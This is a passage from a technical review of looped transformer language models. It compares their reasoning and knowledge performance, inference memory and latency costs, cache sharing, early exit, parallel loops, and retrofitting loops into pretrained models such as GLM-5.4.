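| 6 layers, looped twice | 93.4 | 88.5 | 35.1 |

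Looped models beat standard models with the same number of parameters in every comparison. At equal compute, the two smaller looped models beat the 12-layer standard model by a wide margin on the longest expressions. The 6-layer looped model only matches the standard model on those expressions, and scores six points lower on expressions with 16 operations.

A 12-layer standard model could copy any of these looped models exactly by giving several layers the same weights. Its failure at 24 operations must therefore come from training, which did not find such a solution within the fixed number of steps. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that sharing weights helps because it leaves far fewer possible solutions to search through.

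The second test uses questions like "Who is the instructor of the teacher of Bob?", but with three relations instead of two. Zhu and colleagues arranged 500 people in five groups of 100 and linked each person to people in the next group through 20 relations, which gives 800,000 possible three-step questions. They trained models on 2.5% to 25% of these and tested them on 3,000 others. A standard model may need a second copy of a fact in a later layer to use that fact after another lookup, whereas a looped model can go back to the same copy.

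A 6-layer model needed fewer training questions the more times it looped, with no change in parameter count. The comparison at equal compute is less reliable. Six layers looped four times learned faster than 24 distinct layers, but with 120,000 training questions the 24-layer model did not do significantly better than the 6-layer one. Zhu and colleagues suspect that chance or poor tuning explains this result and call for further experiments.

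Ouro's MMLU scores by subject, compared after one loop and after four, give mixed evidence. Elementary mathematics rose from 31% to 79%, while a category of facts about the world rose only from 36% to 39%. However, high school government and politics rose from 39% to 80%, and abstract algebra only from 27% to 36%. The baseline has the same number of parameters and uses a quarter of the compute, but it is a poor stand-in for a standard model because it is Ouro itself stopped after one loop.

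### When the facts become available

Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, trained small looped models on similar biographies and tested how much of each fact could be read from the hidden state after every loop. The models reached half of their final score after 23% to 65% of their depth, later when they had memorised more people. Standard models with the same width and executed depth, and so about the same compute, reached that point after 81% to 88%. When a fact is available earlier, a looped model has more layers left in which to use it.

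Simple recall does not need the extra loops. When Massoli and colleagues trained the models to answer after every loop, as Ouro does, nearly all the information was readable after the first loop.

The experiments on chains of facts used models from *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026), which are given only a starting entity and a list of relations and must supply the links from memory. The intermediate entities appeared in the hidden states in the right order. Replacing the representation of one entity partway through a ten-step chain changed the later entities and the final answer. When the replacement represented the same entity, reached through a different relation, the answer stayed the same in over 99.5% of cases. The looped model therefore uses the intermediate results to reach its answer. But the interventions did not include a standard model, so they cannot show that looped models do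 this better than standard ones.

More loops do not keep adding useful steps. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) finds that each loop often repeats the processing stages that a standard model goes through once, and that the hidden states tend to settle into a fixed cycle. In *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to track the state of a simple machine and answer at loop 32. The models got every answer right at loop 32, but only 22% of those answers were still right at loop 64.

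### Adding memory to a looped model

If loops supply computation steps but no storage, a designer could add storage separately. Frey, Shomali and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers*, tried this with a 12-layer model of about 200 million parameters, trained on 14 billion tokens. Each layer can run up to three, five or seven times before the next begins, and it outputs an average of the results from each pass, weighted by an exit gate. The memory has 1,024 learned entries for each layer and 512 shared by all layers, about 10 million parameters in total. Learned gates control how much of it enters the hidden state.

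The table compares the three-pass model with standard models that match its parameter count (12 layers) or its compute (36 layers). Bits per byte is measured only on the correct answers, and lower is better.

| Model | Stored parameters | Commonsense accuracy | Commonsense, bits per byte | Maths, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 12 layers | 200 million | 47.7% | 0.859 | 2.163 |
| Looped, up to 3 passes | 200 million | 50.1% | 0.813 | 1.687 |
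| Standard, 36 layers | 332 million | 52.3% | 0.780 | 1.801 |
| Standard, 12 wider layers | 210 million | 45.9% | 0.823 | 2.108 |
| Looped, with memory | 210 million | 51.1% | 0.794 | 1.616 |
| Standard, 36 wider layers | 480 million | 53.5% | 0.749 | 1.761 |

Looping lowers the maths figure by 22% at equal parameters and by about 6% at equal compute. On commonsense questions it helps a little at equal parameters, but the 36-layer model stays ahead. Raising the limit to seven passes improves maths slightly but worsens commonsense bits per byte, which is the split the hypothesis predicts.

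Memory improves maths as well as commonsense, which makes the split less clear. It worked best when its gates started almost fully open, as in the table. The other two starting points gave commonsense accuracies of 47.2% and 48.1%, both below the looped model without memory. These differences may be partly noise, because the accuracies on individual benchmarks are all multiples of 1/128, which suggests that each benchmark used only 128 questions.

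Frey and colleagues caution that the maths result is measured in bits per byte, not accuracy, so it doesn't show that the model solves more problems. The result may partly reflect a better command of mathematical notation. All the models used the same peak learning rate, which may not suit 12 and 36 layers equally well.

### Do larger models show the same pattern?

The larger experiments of 2026 support a milder version of the hypothesis, in which loops seem to help with factual questions too, but by less. SMELT, which matches compute and parameters, saves somewhat more on code than on web text. In Schwethelm and colleagues' runs at equal training compute, a loop helped more with reading comprehension than with factual knowledge, but more with either than with ordinary text. A gain on factual questions is compatible with a fixed storage capacity, since a model can get better at retrieving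 what it has stored.

Results from the finished models are harder to interpret. The larger Loopie model from Gao and colleagues and Ouro's base models compare most favourably with Qwen3 on maths tests. But neither comparison matches parameters or training compute, and both training sets include worked solutions, which would help with maths in any architecture.

*RecurTrace* (2026), which adds loops to pretrained models, comes closest to a negative result. When the starting model was stronger, looping a block without added memory changed the hidden states but added no new information. The loss fell only when the model could also read from a memory of its earlier loops. This doesn't contradict the Mano results, because loops added after pretraining may behave differently from loops present throughout it. But it does show that repeating a block is not enough to improve reasoning.

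### One forward pass or a long written solution?

Mano, the three-step questions and the artificial tasks all require the model to answer immediately, without writing out intermediate steps. This favours looped models, because a standard model usually gets more sequential steps by writing them out. If asked about the instructor of Bob's teacher, for example, it could first write the teacher's name and then look up the instructor. The looped model's advantage could shrink or disappear if both models were allowed to do this.

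Loops could still help by making each written token more reliable, since a small gain in a single forward pass could matter a great deal over a long solution. If a solution has 1,000 steps, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a fatal error, about 37% of attempts succeed. Halving the error rate raises that to about 61%.

The Ouro Thinking models show that loops and written reasoning can work together. On AIME 2025, the 1.4B version scores 0.3% with one loop, 25.0% with two and 46.3% with four, writing out its reasoning each time. But this again compares one model with itself, so compute rises with each loop while the parameter count stays the same. Standard models did better in Zhu and colleagues' equal-compute runs on ordinary text, but those runs used only benchmarks such as HellaSwag and ARC, which need no written solution. None of these studies includes a direct test, which would train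 a looped and a standard model with equal compute on the same worked solutions, then compare them with and without written steps.

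## What does looping cost when the model is used?

Generating text takes memory for the weights and the KV cache, and computation and time for each token. Compared with a standard model that does the same amount of computation, a looped model clearly needs less only of the memory for weights.

### The four costs in one example

The table below compares a 2.6B model looped four times with two standard models, one of the same size and one with about 10 billion parameters. Both 2.6B models have Ouro-2.6B's layout of 48 layers and a width of 2,048. The 10B model is hypothetical, with 48 layers and a width of 4,096. All three store every number in two bytes and use full-width keys and values. The computing row counts two operations for each parameter used and excludes comparing tokens in attention. The figures assume one user is generating text, with 4,096 tokens already in the cache, on a chip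 that reads 1,000 GB of memory per second.

| Cost | 2.6B standard | 2.6B looped four times | 10B standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for weights | 5.2 GB | 5.2 GB | 20 GB |
| Memory for KV cache | 1.6 GB | 6.4 GB | 3.2 GB |
| Computing per token | 5.2 billion FLOPs | 20.8 billion FLOPs | 20 billion FLOPs |
| Delay per token | 7 ms | 27 ms | 23 ms |

With few users, a chip spends most of its time fetching data rather than doing arithmetic, so the delay is roughly

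delay ≈ (loops × size of weights + users × size of each user's cache) ÷ reading speed.

The formula counts the weights once per loop because the whole stack is too large to stay in the chip's fast on-board memory. *LoopKV* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a fixed overhead to this formula, which then predicted the peak speed of several compressed versions of Ouro-1.4B to within 3%.

So the looped model is about as slow as the 10B model. It saves 14.8 GB on weights, but each token in the cache takes twice as much space. Once the cache holds about 19,000 tokens across all users, the looped model needs more memory in total. Many newer models let several attention heads share keys and values. If both models did this in groups of four, the looped model would need more memory only after about 75,000 tokens. The difference in cache size also depends on the standard model's shape. A 10B model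 as narrow as Ouro would need about 192 layers, and its cache would be as large as the looped model's.

*FlashLoop* (2026) reports that a looped model with about a third of the parameters can be slower and need more memory than a standard model of equal performance. *There Is No Free Loop* (2026) adds a loop to trained models of 0.8 to 9 billion parameters and runs them on one Nvidia H100. Each token took 22% to 26% longer, the cache grew by 25% to 33%, and throughput (tokens generated per second across all users) fell by 20% to 23%.

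### Can the loops share a cache?

A looped model has to cache separate keys and values for each loop. Every loop computes them with the same matrices but from different hidden states, so the results differ. On its third pass over a token, a layer uses the keys that earlier tokens produced in that layer on their third pass. *Looped Latent Attention* (2026) points out that four loops over 24 layers therefore need as much cache as a 96-layer model. In Ouro-1.4B, this comes to 768 KiB per token.

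Zhu and colleagues tested whether Ouro-1.4B could keep one set of entries instead of four while it generates an answer. Scores are in percent.

| Cache used during generation | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| All four loops | 78.92 | 82.40 |
| First loop only | 18.73 | 8.43 |
| Last loop only | 78.85 | 80.40 |
| Average of the four | 78.73 | 78.52 |

Keeping only the last loop's cache entries for the answer lowers the score by 0.07 points on GSM8K and two points on MATH500. Sharing entries for the prompt lowered the GSM8K score by more than ten points. If the prompt has to keep all four sets of entries, the cache shrinks by much less than a factor of four. With a 3,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer, it would shrink by only 19%.

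Later tests by Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching*, were much less favourable for Ouro-1.4B. When each loop overwrote a single set of cache entries for the prompt and the answer, the model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 78.09% to 0.23%. With one set for the first loop and another shared by the remaining three, it was 72.40%. Huginn, tested at 16 loops, did slightly better with a single set (32.52%) than with a separate set for each loop (30.93%), and its cache shrank by a factor of 8.5. Neither model was trained to share a cache, so how well sharing works seems to depend on the model.

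The length of the answer also matters. When Zhou and colleagues let the Thinking version of Ouro-1.4B write up to 8,000 tokens, making every loop use the last loop's cache entries lowered its MATH500 score by 44.4 points. Zhu and colleagues had tested the base model with worked examples in the prompt, where answers are probably much shorter and errors have less time to build up. Last-loop reuse is therefore not a safe default for a reasoning model. Letting only the third loop read the fourth loop's entries caused a loss of at most one point. Schwethelm and colleagues report that Vendrell and colleagues recovered most of the loss from last-loop reuse by building cache sharing into Ouro's training.

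Another option is to compress the cache. LoopKV measures how much damage storing entries less precisely does at each layer in each loop. It then stores the entries for that layer and loop as 4-bit or 2-bit numbers, or uses the last loop's entries instead. This makes the cache for Ouro-1.4B 35% smaller than using 4 bits throughout, with no significant loss of average accuracy on six benchmarks. FlashLoop, which also needs no retraining, reports up to six times less cache memory and a speedup of up to 1.64 times.

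Some methods developed for standard models, such as skipping the cache entries of tokens that receive little attention, work less well in looped models. In Ouro-1.4B, skipping these entries in all four loops did 1.8 times as much damage as the total from skipping them in each loop alone. In standard models, the equivalent ratio was at most 1.17. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to each loop making nearly the same error, which the next loop processes again.

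### Why early exit saves less time than computing

If Ouro stops after an average of 2.5 loops instead of four, its computation per generated token falls by a factor of 1.6. A server rarely speeds up by that much, because it generates text for many users in one batch so that it can read the weights once and apply them to every user's current token, and those tokens finish after different numbers of loops.

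Schwethelm and colleagues trace this for Ouro on a batch of 64 texts. One token exits after the second loop, 29 after the third and 34 after the fourth.

| Pass through the layers | Exited tokens leave gaps | New tokens fill the gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 in loop 1 | 64 in loop 1 |
| 2 | 64 in loop 2 | 64 in loop 2 |
| 3 | 63 in loop 3 | 63 in loop 3, 1 in loop 1 |
| 4 | 34 in loop 4 | 34 in loop 4, 1 in loop 2, 29 in loop 1 |

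If the gaps stay empty, the model does 12% less computing but still makes four passes. The fourth pass handles about half as many tokens as the first but may take nearly as long, because the chip has to read all the weights either way. Filling each gap as soon as a token exits, as in the throughput tests of Mixture-of-Recursions, remedies this. Here, the next token of the same text fills the gap.

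Schwethelm and colleagues built a complete serving system around this idea. The server cannot prepare the next batch until it has been determined which tokens exit, so the chip sits idle after every loop. To avoid this, they trained a gate that predicts the exit one loop in advance. Accuracy did not fall, but every token must run at least two loops. At the exit thresholds they selected, Ouro-1.4B generated 1.32 to 1.53 times as many tokens per second as it did with four loops for every token, which was 96% to 99% of the speedup they estimated was possible. Huginn reached 1.30 to 1.37 times, and did best when the gaps left by exited tokens stayed empty, because its unshared layers add substantial overhead to bringing in new tokens.

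Prompts limit the gain because the system processes them at full depth. Processing them took 3.7% to 36% of the chip's time in these tests. At 36%, a 1.6-fold speedup in generation becomes a 1.32-fold speedup overall. The speedups are relative to Ouro running four loops, so a 1.5-fold speedup still leaves Ouro far slower than a standard model with the same number of parameters.

*CHASE* measured a similar shortfall in small looped models built on Mamba. Exiting after an average of 2.76 loops implied a speedup of 1.45 times, but the measured speedup was 1.29 times with 16 texts in a batch. With a single text, its 140M model got no faster.

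As in Mixture-of-Recursions, early exit leaves the cache without some entries that later tokens need. Filling the gaps with copies of the exited token's last entries usually preserves accuracy but saves no memory. A single shared set of entries avoids the gaps, but a model without the right training can then perform very badly, as Ouro did when it scored 0.23%.

### Running the loops in parallel

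Ordinary loops have to wait for one another because each needs the previous loop's output for the same token. ByteDance's Parallel Loop Transformer (PLT) removes the wait by using the previous token's output instead. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Parallel Loop Transformer for Efficient Test-Time Computation Scaling*, define the input to loop ℓ at token n as

input(n, ℓ) = embedding(n) + output(n − 1, ℓ − 1).

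The first loop gets only the embedding. The table follows three loops through "The old bridge collapsed", treating each word as one token.

| Newest token | Loop 1 receives | Loop 2 receives | Loop 3 receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| old | "old" | "old" + loop 1 output at "The" | "old" + loop 2 output at "The" |
| bridge | "bridge" | "bridge" + loop 1 output at "old" | "bridge" + loop 2 output at "old" |
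| collapsed | "collapsed" | "collapsed" + loop 1 output at "bridge" | "collapsed" + loop 2 output at "bridge" |

Everything in a row is available as soon as the newest token is known, so the model can treat the three loops as a small batch and read the weights once. In the "bridge" row, the third loop's output predicts "collapsed". The computation for that prediction went through the first loop at "The", the second at "old" and the third at "bridge".

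PLT does as much arithmetic as an ordinary looped model, but the chip does much of it while it would otherwise be waiting for data. Training and prompt processing still run the loops one after another, so they don't save time this way.

To save memory, every loop reads the first loop's cache. Each later loop also keeps its own entries for the latest 64 tokens, and a small gate combines the two attention results. The next table shows the effect of each step on an MoE model with 13 billion stored parameters and 680 million active ones, trained on 150 billion tokens. Wu and colleagues measured delay and cache size with a batch size of four and 5,000-token prompts.

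| Model | Average accuracy | Delay per token | KV cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 34.7% | 4.8 ms | 280 MB |
| Looped twice | 39.7% | 9.4 ms | 560 MB |
| Loops in parallel | 39.6% | 5.9 ms | 560 MB |
| Parallel, with shared cache | 36.2% | 4.8 ms | 280 MB |
| Full PLT, two loops | 39.7% | 4.9 ms | 284 MB |
| Full PLT, three loops | 40.8% | 5.0 ms | 287 MB |

With 64 texts in a batch, the two-loop PLT was still only 4% slower than the standard model. But the two models had the same number of parameters, so PLT used about twice the training compute. A second experiment compared models with similar scores, which is closer to the choice someone deploying a model faces. A two-loop PLT with 1.7 billion active parameters and 40 billion stored scored 62.6% on average, against 62.1% for a standard model with 2.5 billion active and 60 billion stored. The PLT's delay was about 30% lower and its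 cache a third smaller, though it did roughly 36% more computing per token, judging by active parameters.

On individual benchmarks, PLT did better on MMLU (77.3% against 75.1%) but worse on MATH (43.5% against 48.6%) and BBH (66.7% against 70.9%), the opposite of what one would expect if loops mainly help reasoning. The shift between tokens may be one reason. A later loop receives the previous token's state instead of the current token's own (*LoopCoder-v2*, 2026), so the newest token passes through the layers only once before the model predicts what follows it. PLT also had a third fewer layers than the standard model, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

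*How to Loop Your Transformer* could not reproduce PLT's quality. In its 200M-parameter models, the original two-loop PLT did about as well as a model without looping. The researchers found that the embedding and the previous token's state differ greatly in size, so the larger can drown out the smaller when PLT adds them. Their version normalises each separately, then averages them using weights from a small learned gate. At 1 billion parameters and two loops, it had a lower loss than ordinary looping at every training budget shown. With four loops it remained competitive, but fell further behind a version that passes on the current token's own state.

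This improved version keeps a full cache for each loop, so it loses PLT's memory saving and would probably be slower too. In ByteDance's tests with four texts in a batch, parallel loops with separate caches took 23% longer per token than the standard model. With 64 texts, they took 50% longer. Normalising the inputs also helped the shared-cache design, which came close to the quality of separate caches in smaller models. *InfuseLoop* (2026) also combines parallel loops with one shared cache, and reports that delay grows only modestly as loops are added.

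### When are fewer parameters worth the extra computing?

Looping makes the most sense on a device with little memory and one user, such as a phone. With weights compressed to 4 bits, a 2.6B model takes 1.3 GB, while a 10B model takes 5 GB and may not fit. If the device reads 50 GB per second, reading the weights alone limits the 2.6B model with four loops to about 10 tokens per second. That is usable, but the same model without loops could generate about 38 and use the extra tokens to write out its reasoning.

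Even on a phone, looping saves memory only if the texts are short or the cache is compressed. If the weights in the earlier example are reduced to 4 bits each while the cache stays at two bytes per number, the looped model loses its memory advantage over the 10B model after about 4,700 tokens.

The case for ordinary looping is weak on a busy server. All users share one copy of the weights, so looping saves little memory per user, while each user adds to the cache and the computation. Long documents and long written solutions add more of both. Once arithmetic is the bottleneck, a repeated layer takes as long as a new one, and the scaling laws for dense models favour the new one. SMELT is a partial exception because it matches the standard model's computation and nearly matches its cache size.

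Parallel loops suit a server with spare computing capacity, particularly when replying quickly to each user matters more than total throughput. They are also attractive for large MoE models, whose weights can take up many chips. For a heavily loaded server, a fair test would compare PLT with a standard model of equal quality, running each at its largest possible batch size.

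## Which released models use loops, and were they looped from the start?

Huginn, Ouro and Loopie had loops from the start of pretraining. GLM-5.4, which the Chinese company Z.ai announced in November 2026, began as a standard model with about 750 billion parameters, and Z.ai added the loop through further training, a method researchers call retrofitting. Retrofitting takes much less compute than using loops throughout pretraining, but it makes the benefit of the loop harder to isolate, because further training alone can improve a model.

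### Looping from the start on a smaller budget

In *Closing the Loop*, Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues (2026) tried both routes. Their from-scratch model has Ouro's design, with 1.4 billion parameters and four loops, but they trained it on only 310 billion tokens, using about 3% of Ouro's training compute. They also trained standard models of 1.4 and 3.9 billion parameters on the same text, which provides, at a smaller scale, the comparison missing from the Ouro paper.

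The table gives scores in percent. With three loops, the looped model uses about as much compute per token as the 3.9B model. DROP tests reading comprehension.

| Test | Standard, 1.4B | Looped, 1.4B, three loops | Standard, 3.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 69.1 | 81.6 | 82.8 |
| MATH | 54.1 | 63.6 | 64.5 |
| DROP | 38.6 | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| MMLU | 46.5 | 55.9 | 58.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 17.5 | 24.3 | 28.2 |
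| HellaSwag | 57.3 | 58.9 | 67.9 |

The looped model closes more than 90% of the gap between the two standard models on GSM8K, MATH and DROP, but only 63% on MMLU-Pro and 15% on HellaSwag. This fits the hypothesis that loops help reasoning more than knowledge. The looped model has almost two-thirds fewer parameters than the 3.9B model, but it took 1.4 times as much compute to train and scores lower in every row.

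Marchenko and colleagues also found that, early in some runs, the exit gate learned to stop after the first loop. The later loops then received no gradient, and the model kept training as a standard transformer, although its loss looked normal. Raising the learning rate gradually over the first 1,000 steps prevented this collapse when β, the weight on the entropy term, was 0.15. When the gate did collapse at that value, it recovered within about 1,000 steps, but at 0.05 it stayed collapsed until the run ended.

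### How retrofitting works

Suppose a loop increases the compute needed to train on each token by 40%. Looping throughout pretraining then takes 40% more compute than training the standard version, while looping only in the last quarter of training adds 10%. A group that starts from a model someone else has published needs compute only for the conversion.

The first language models of this kind used loops to make a model smaller. *Relaxed Recursive Transformers* (2024), an earlier paper by several of the researchers behind Mixture-of-Recursions, replaces the layers of a pretrained model with a shared block. The executed depth stays the same, while the stored parameters fall. If two original layers have weight matrices W₁ and W₂, one option is to start the shared layer from their average, W. Each loop t then uses

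W + BₜAₜ,

where the product of the thin matrices Bₜ and Aₜ is that loop's low-rank correction, or LoRA module. For a matrix of 2,048 by 2,048, which holds 4.2 million numbers, a correction of rank 32 needs only 131,000, or about 3%.

The correction should start close to Wₜ − W, the difference between the original layer and the shared one. *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* (2025), a thesis that includes the method, describes using a truncated singular value decomposition to find the closest matrix of the chosen rank. At a low rank, the model loses some of what it had learned and needs further training to repair the loss, but at full rank the corrected layers would equal the originals and nothing would be saved.

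After 15 billion tokens of such training, a recursive version of Google's Gemma with about 1 billion parameters beat two standard models, TinyLlama and Pythia. This is weak evidence about the effect of looping, because the recursive model inherited Gemma's pretraining and the other two did not.

Most later work keeps every layer and adds passes, which makes the model deeper without making it larger. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) identifies two difficulties with this: preserving what the original model could do, and keeping the hidden states that re-enter the block similar to those it learned to process. The second difficulty arises because a block in the middle of the stack was trained on the output of the layer before it, which can look quite different from the block's own output.

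One solution is to introduce the loop gradually, as McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025) did in *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* to convert models of about 1 billion parameters. According to *There Is No Free Loop*, the conversion took about 50 billion tokens, after which the extra passes helped with mathematics. Another method, Encode–Think–Decode, loops a few layers near the middle and repeats the last stage of the original model's pretraining with the loop in place, also for about 50 billion tokens.

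Marchenko and colleagues needed only one extra number to make the second pass work. They looped the whole of Qwen3-1.7B three times. When each pass simply received the output of the last, the second and third predictions stayed 0.01 to 0.02 nats worse than the first. They then mixed the original token embedding e back in:

input to the next loop = w × e + (1 − w) × previous output,

with w starting at 0.99. At the start of the conversion, the second pass therefore gets almost the same input as the first and makes almost the same prediction. Training can then lower w as the model learns to use its earlier output. After this change, the later predictions ended about 0.02 nats better than the first.

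The second of the three loops stops learning if the gate stops selecting it, and in one run its loss rose to about 10 nats. Splitting 5% of the total weight equally among the three loops, regardless of the gate's output, kept that loss low. Adding a separate rank-32 correction for each loop made little difference, which suggests that the corrections in *Relaxed Recursive Transformers* matter mainly when a conversion removes layers.

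The third loop improved the loss by less than 0.001 nats, so Marchenko and colleagues evaluated the converted model with two loops. It beat the original Qwen3-1.7B on most benchmarks after both had trained further on the same text. Qwen3-4B, which needs somewhat more compute per token, remained stronger. The looped model also had a separate output layer with 311 million parameters, about 18% of the original model's size, so its parameter count does not exactly match that of Qwen3-1.7B.

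### Does the loop help, or the further training?

*There Is No Free Loop* tests this with pairs of models. Two Microsoft researchers, Sukthanker and Cameron, fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3.5 base models on worked solutions, each once with a loop through about a quarter of its layers and once without. Both models in a pair trained on the same batches in the same order. The table gives average accuracy in percent. The first three rows cover GSM8K and MATH500, and the last two also include AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the science questions of GPQA Diamond.

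| Starting model | Fine-tuning tokens | Without loop | With loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 100 million | 44.2 | 48.3 |
| 4B | 100 million | 82.7 | 82.3 |
| 9B | 100 million | 86.5 | 85.9 |
| 4B | 400–464 million | 59.7 | 59.7 |
| 9B | 400–464 million | 67.6 | 66.3 |

Only the smallest model gained significantly. Much of its gain came from finishing more answers, because a small model often repeats itself until it runs out of tokens. Forcing the standard 0.8B model to stop reasoning and answer shortly before the limit raised its accuracy from 44% to 54%, more than the loop did. When both models followed this rule, the looped model scored 57.3% and the standard model 54.8%, even though the standard model could use as much inference compute.

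The larger models still had room to improve. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the standard 9B model scored more than 12 points higher than the 4B model, but the loop changed the 4B model's scores by at most half a point.

These conversions were short, however; the successful ones above used at least thirty times as many tokens. The Microsoft researchers therefore also continued pretraining two models for up to 5.2 billion tokens. After about 0.5 billion tokens, the looped models had a slightly lower loss than their standard counterparts. But at 5 billion tokens, the looped 0.8B model still performed worse than a standard counterpart trained on 25% more text with the same compute.

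Most retrofits loop the middle layers. But in a search of the 4B and 9B Qwen3.5 models for the span that best preserved predictions, the first eight or so layers scored best, and several spans near the middle scored as harmful. In a separate test on Qwen3-8B, light training largely erased the differences between a carefully chosen span and the alternatives on three benchmarks.

### GLM-5.4

Mynavi News' *「GLM-5.4」発表。新アーキテクチャ「Loop Transformer」で推論能力を強化* (2026) dates the announcement of GLM-5.4 to 23 November 2026. The model runs 28 layers of GLM-5 twice, and the second pass starts from the result of the first. It accepts texts of up to a million tokens.

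*Yapay zekâda ezber bozan mimari*, a report on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, describes three changes that make the second pass workable. The first is a gated update, which controls how much the second pass changes each token's hidden state. When the gate is nearly closed, the result of the first pass stays almost unchanged, so the model can avoid damaging predictions that were already good. A difficult token can receive a larger change. The gate does not reduce computation, because every token still goes through the 28 layers again.

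The second change is a hybrid KV cache, which avoids storing a second full set of keys and values for the 28 layers. The second pass reuses the first pass's entries for distant tokens and stores new ones only for a window of nearby tokens. If that window were 1,000 tokens, the second pass would add 0.1% to these layers' cache in a million-token context, instead of doubling it. ByteDance's Parallel Loop Transformer saves memory in much the same way.

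The third concerns sparse attention, in which each token attends to a selected set of earlier tokens instead of all of them. Choosing that set takes computation, especially in a long text, so the second pass saves time by reusing the positions that the first pass selected. As a result, the second pass cannot attend to a distant token that the first pass did not select, even if the first pass's result shows that the token is relevant.

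Z.ai's main evidence for the method is a test on a 30-billion-parameter model. The company reports that looping raised accuracy from 19.17% to 30.42% on AIME 2025 and from 47.58% to 56.26% on GPQA Diamond. iXBT's *Z.ai представила ИИ-модель GLM-5.4* (2026) reports that it increased total training cost by about 10%.

These are large gains. On AIME 2025, 11 points is more than three of the 30 problems, and the scores are consistent with averaging over eight attempts per problem, which would reduce the noise.

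iXBT calls the comparison controlled, but public accounts of the test don't give enough detail about how Z.ai trained the standard model to show whether the loop caused the 11-point gain. If both models trained on the same text throughout, the second pass accounts for the extra 10%, and a standard model would be unlikely to gain 11 points from 10% more text of the same kind. If only the looped model received the additional training, some of the gain may come from the text, particularly if it contained many worked solutions. In the Microsoft experiments, tripling the fine-tuning data raised the standard 0.8B model's score by six points.

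The starting scores are also low for a model of this size. Ouro's 1.4B Thinking model scores more than twice as high on AIME 2025, so Z.ai's test model probably had not been through full reasoning training. That training might have given the standard version some of the improvement that the loop added.

Press accounts differ on why Z.ai retrofitted the loop. According to iXBT, the company said that looped models trained from scratch did worse than standard transformers at equal compute. DonanımHaber reports that a converted model did better than one looped from scratch with the same compute. Both could be true, and a small experiment in *There Is No Free Loop* supports both. At nearly equal training FLOPs, a 113-million-parameter model reached a loss of 3.250 nats without a loop, 3.273 with a loop added late in training and 3.289 with a loop from the start. Scaling studies of dense models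 also support the first claim, though SMELT and Loopie report the opposite for mixture-of-experts models under their own definitions of equal resource use.

Z.ai claims that GLM-5.4 is comparable to models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters, but looping alone could hardly account for this. Even if the 750-billion-parameter model had run every layer twice, and each repeat were as useful as a new layer, it would be equivalent to a model with 1.5 trillion parameters. Better data and training could explain the rest, as could a comparison with larger models that use their parameters poorly.

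According to iXBT, Z.ai did not publish full benchmark tables at launch, and no independent results were available. Subscribers could use the model, but the API was still to come, and Z.ai planned to release the weights after further safety work.

Inc. Russia reports that looping shortened the written reasoning by 10% to 14% on several benchmarks in Z.ai's tests. Even a 14% reduction would fully offset the second pass only if that pass added less than about 16% to the compute per token. With 28 repeated layers that each use roughly the same compute, GLM-5 would need more than 170 layers to stay below that limit, and large mixture-of-experts models usually have fewer than 100. The shorter reasoning therefore offsets some of the added compute, but probably not all of it. Z.ai also acknowledges that the model sometimes reasons for too long and keeps rechecking its conclusions.

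All tokens in GLM-5.4 get the same two passes. Z.ai is studying how to give harder tasks more passes, and it plans to make its next model a much larger looped one.

### Looping a finished model without training

*Training-Free Looped Transformers* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds loops to a published model without changing its weights, by repeating a few middle layers while the model is in use. Earlier studies had found that middle layers can often be skipped or swapped without ruining the output, so repeating them might be safe too.

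Plain repetition usually makes the model worse, because it pushes the hidden state past the point that the later layers expect. Chen and colleagues therefore take smaller steps. If g is the block and K the number of passes, each pass computes

new state = old state + (1/K) × (g(old state) − old state).

Suppose the state is a single number and the block moves it halfway towards 10. Starting from 0, one normal pass gives 5, the value the later layers were trained to receive. Two normal passes give 5 and then 7.5, whereas two half-sized steps give 2.5 and then about 4.4, which is much closer to 5.

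The theory behind this treats a layer as one coarse step along a smooth curve, which several smaller steps would follow more accurately. On the exact curve, the state in the example would end at about 3.9. But the later layers were trained on the coarse result, so a more accurate one isn't necessarily better. The full method therefore blends the result of the small steps with the result of a single normal pass.

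Accuracy depends heavily on which layers are looped. In a 28-layer Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, looping four middle layers raised average accuracy over 16 tasks by 0.55 points, while looping six lowered it by 0.82 and looping all 28 lowered it by 27.7. In mixture-of-experts models, Chen and colleagues had to repeat each layer separately and keep its expert routing fixed, because repeating the whole block sent tokens to different experts on each pass and often reduced accuracy. SMELT, which is trained with its loop, also changes experts between passes but still benefits from looping.

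The largest reported gain is 2.64 points, from 57.1% to 59.8% on MMLU-Pro for a 4B Qwen3 model. Of 45 model and benchmark combinations, 27 improved by more than 0.3 points, 12 barely changed and six got worse. The headline tables show the best configuration for each model family, which favours looping because the best of several noisy results tends to be a lucky one. When Chen and colleagues fixed the settings in advance for a 30B mixture-of-experts model, accuracy rose by 0.2 to 1.1 points. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) earlier reported similarly modest gains.

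These gains did not appear in two larger models. Digisensus' company blog post *Looping transformers on the most popular open-source models* reports October 2026 tests of the method on a 27B Qwen model and a 125B mixture-of-experts model. On all 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions, the five looped versions of the 27B model scored 0.15 to 0.59 points below the original. The testers tried 34 settings for the 125B model on 1,000 questions. The best setting scored 0.7 points above the original, a difference well within chance, but 0.2 points below it on 2,000 new questions.

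This is not an exact replication, because most layers in both models keep a running memory instead of an ordinary KV cache, and the testers had to save and restore that memory before every extra pass. They confirmed that the modified software gave exactly the original answers when it discarded the looped result. They also reproduced the problems described in the original paper. Plain repetition did worse than small steps, and looping the first four layers cut accuracy from 61% to 11%.

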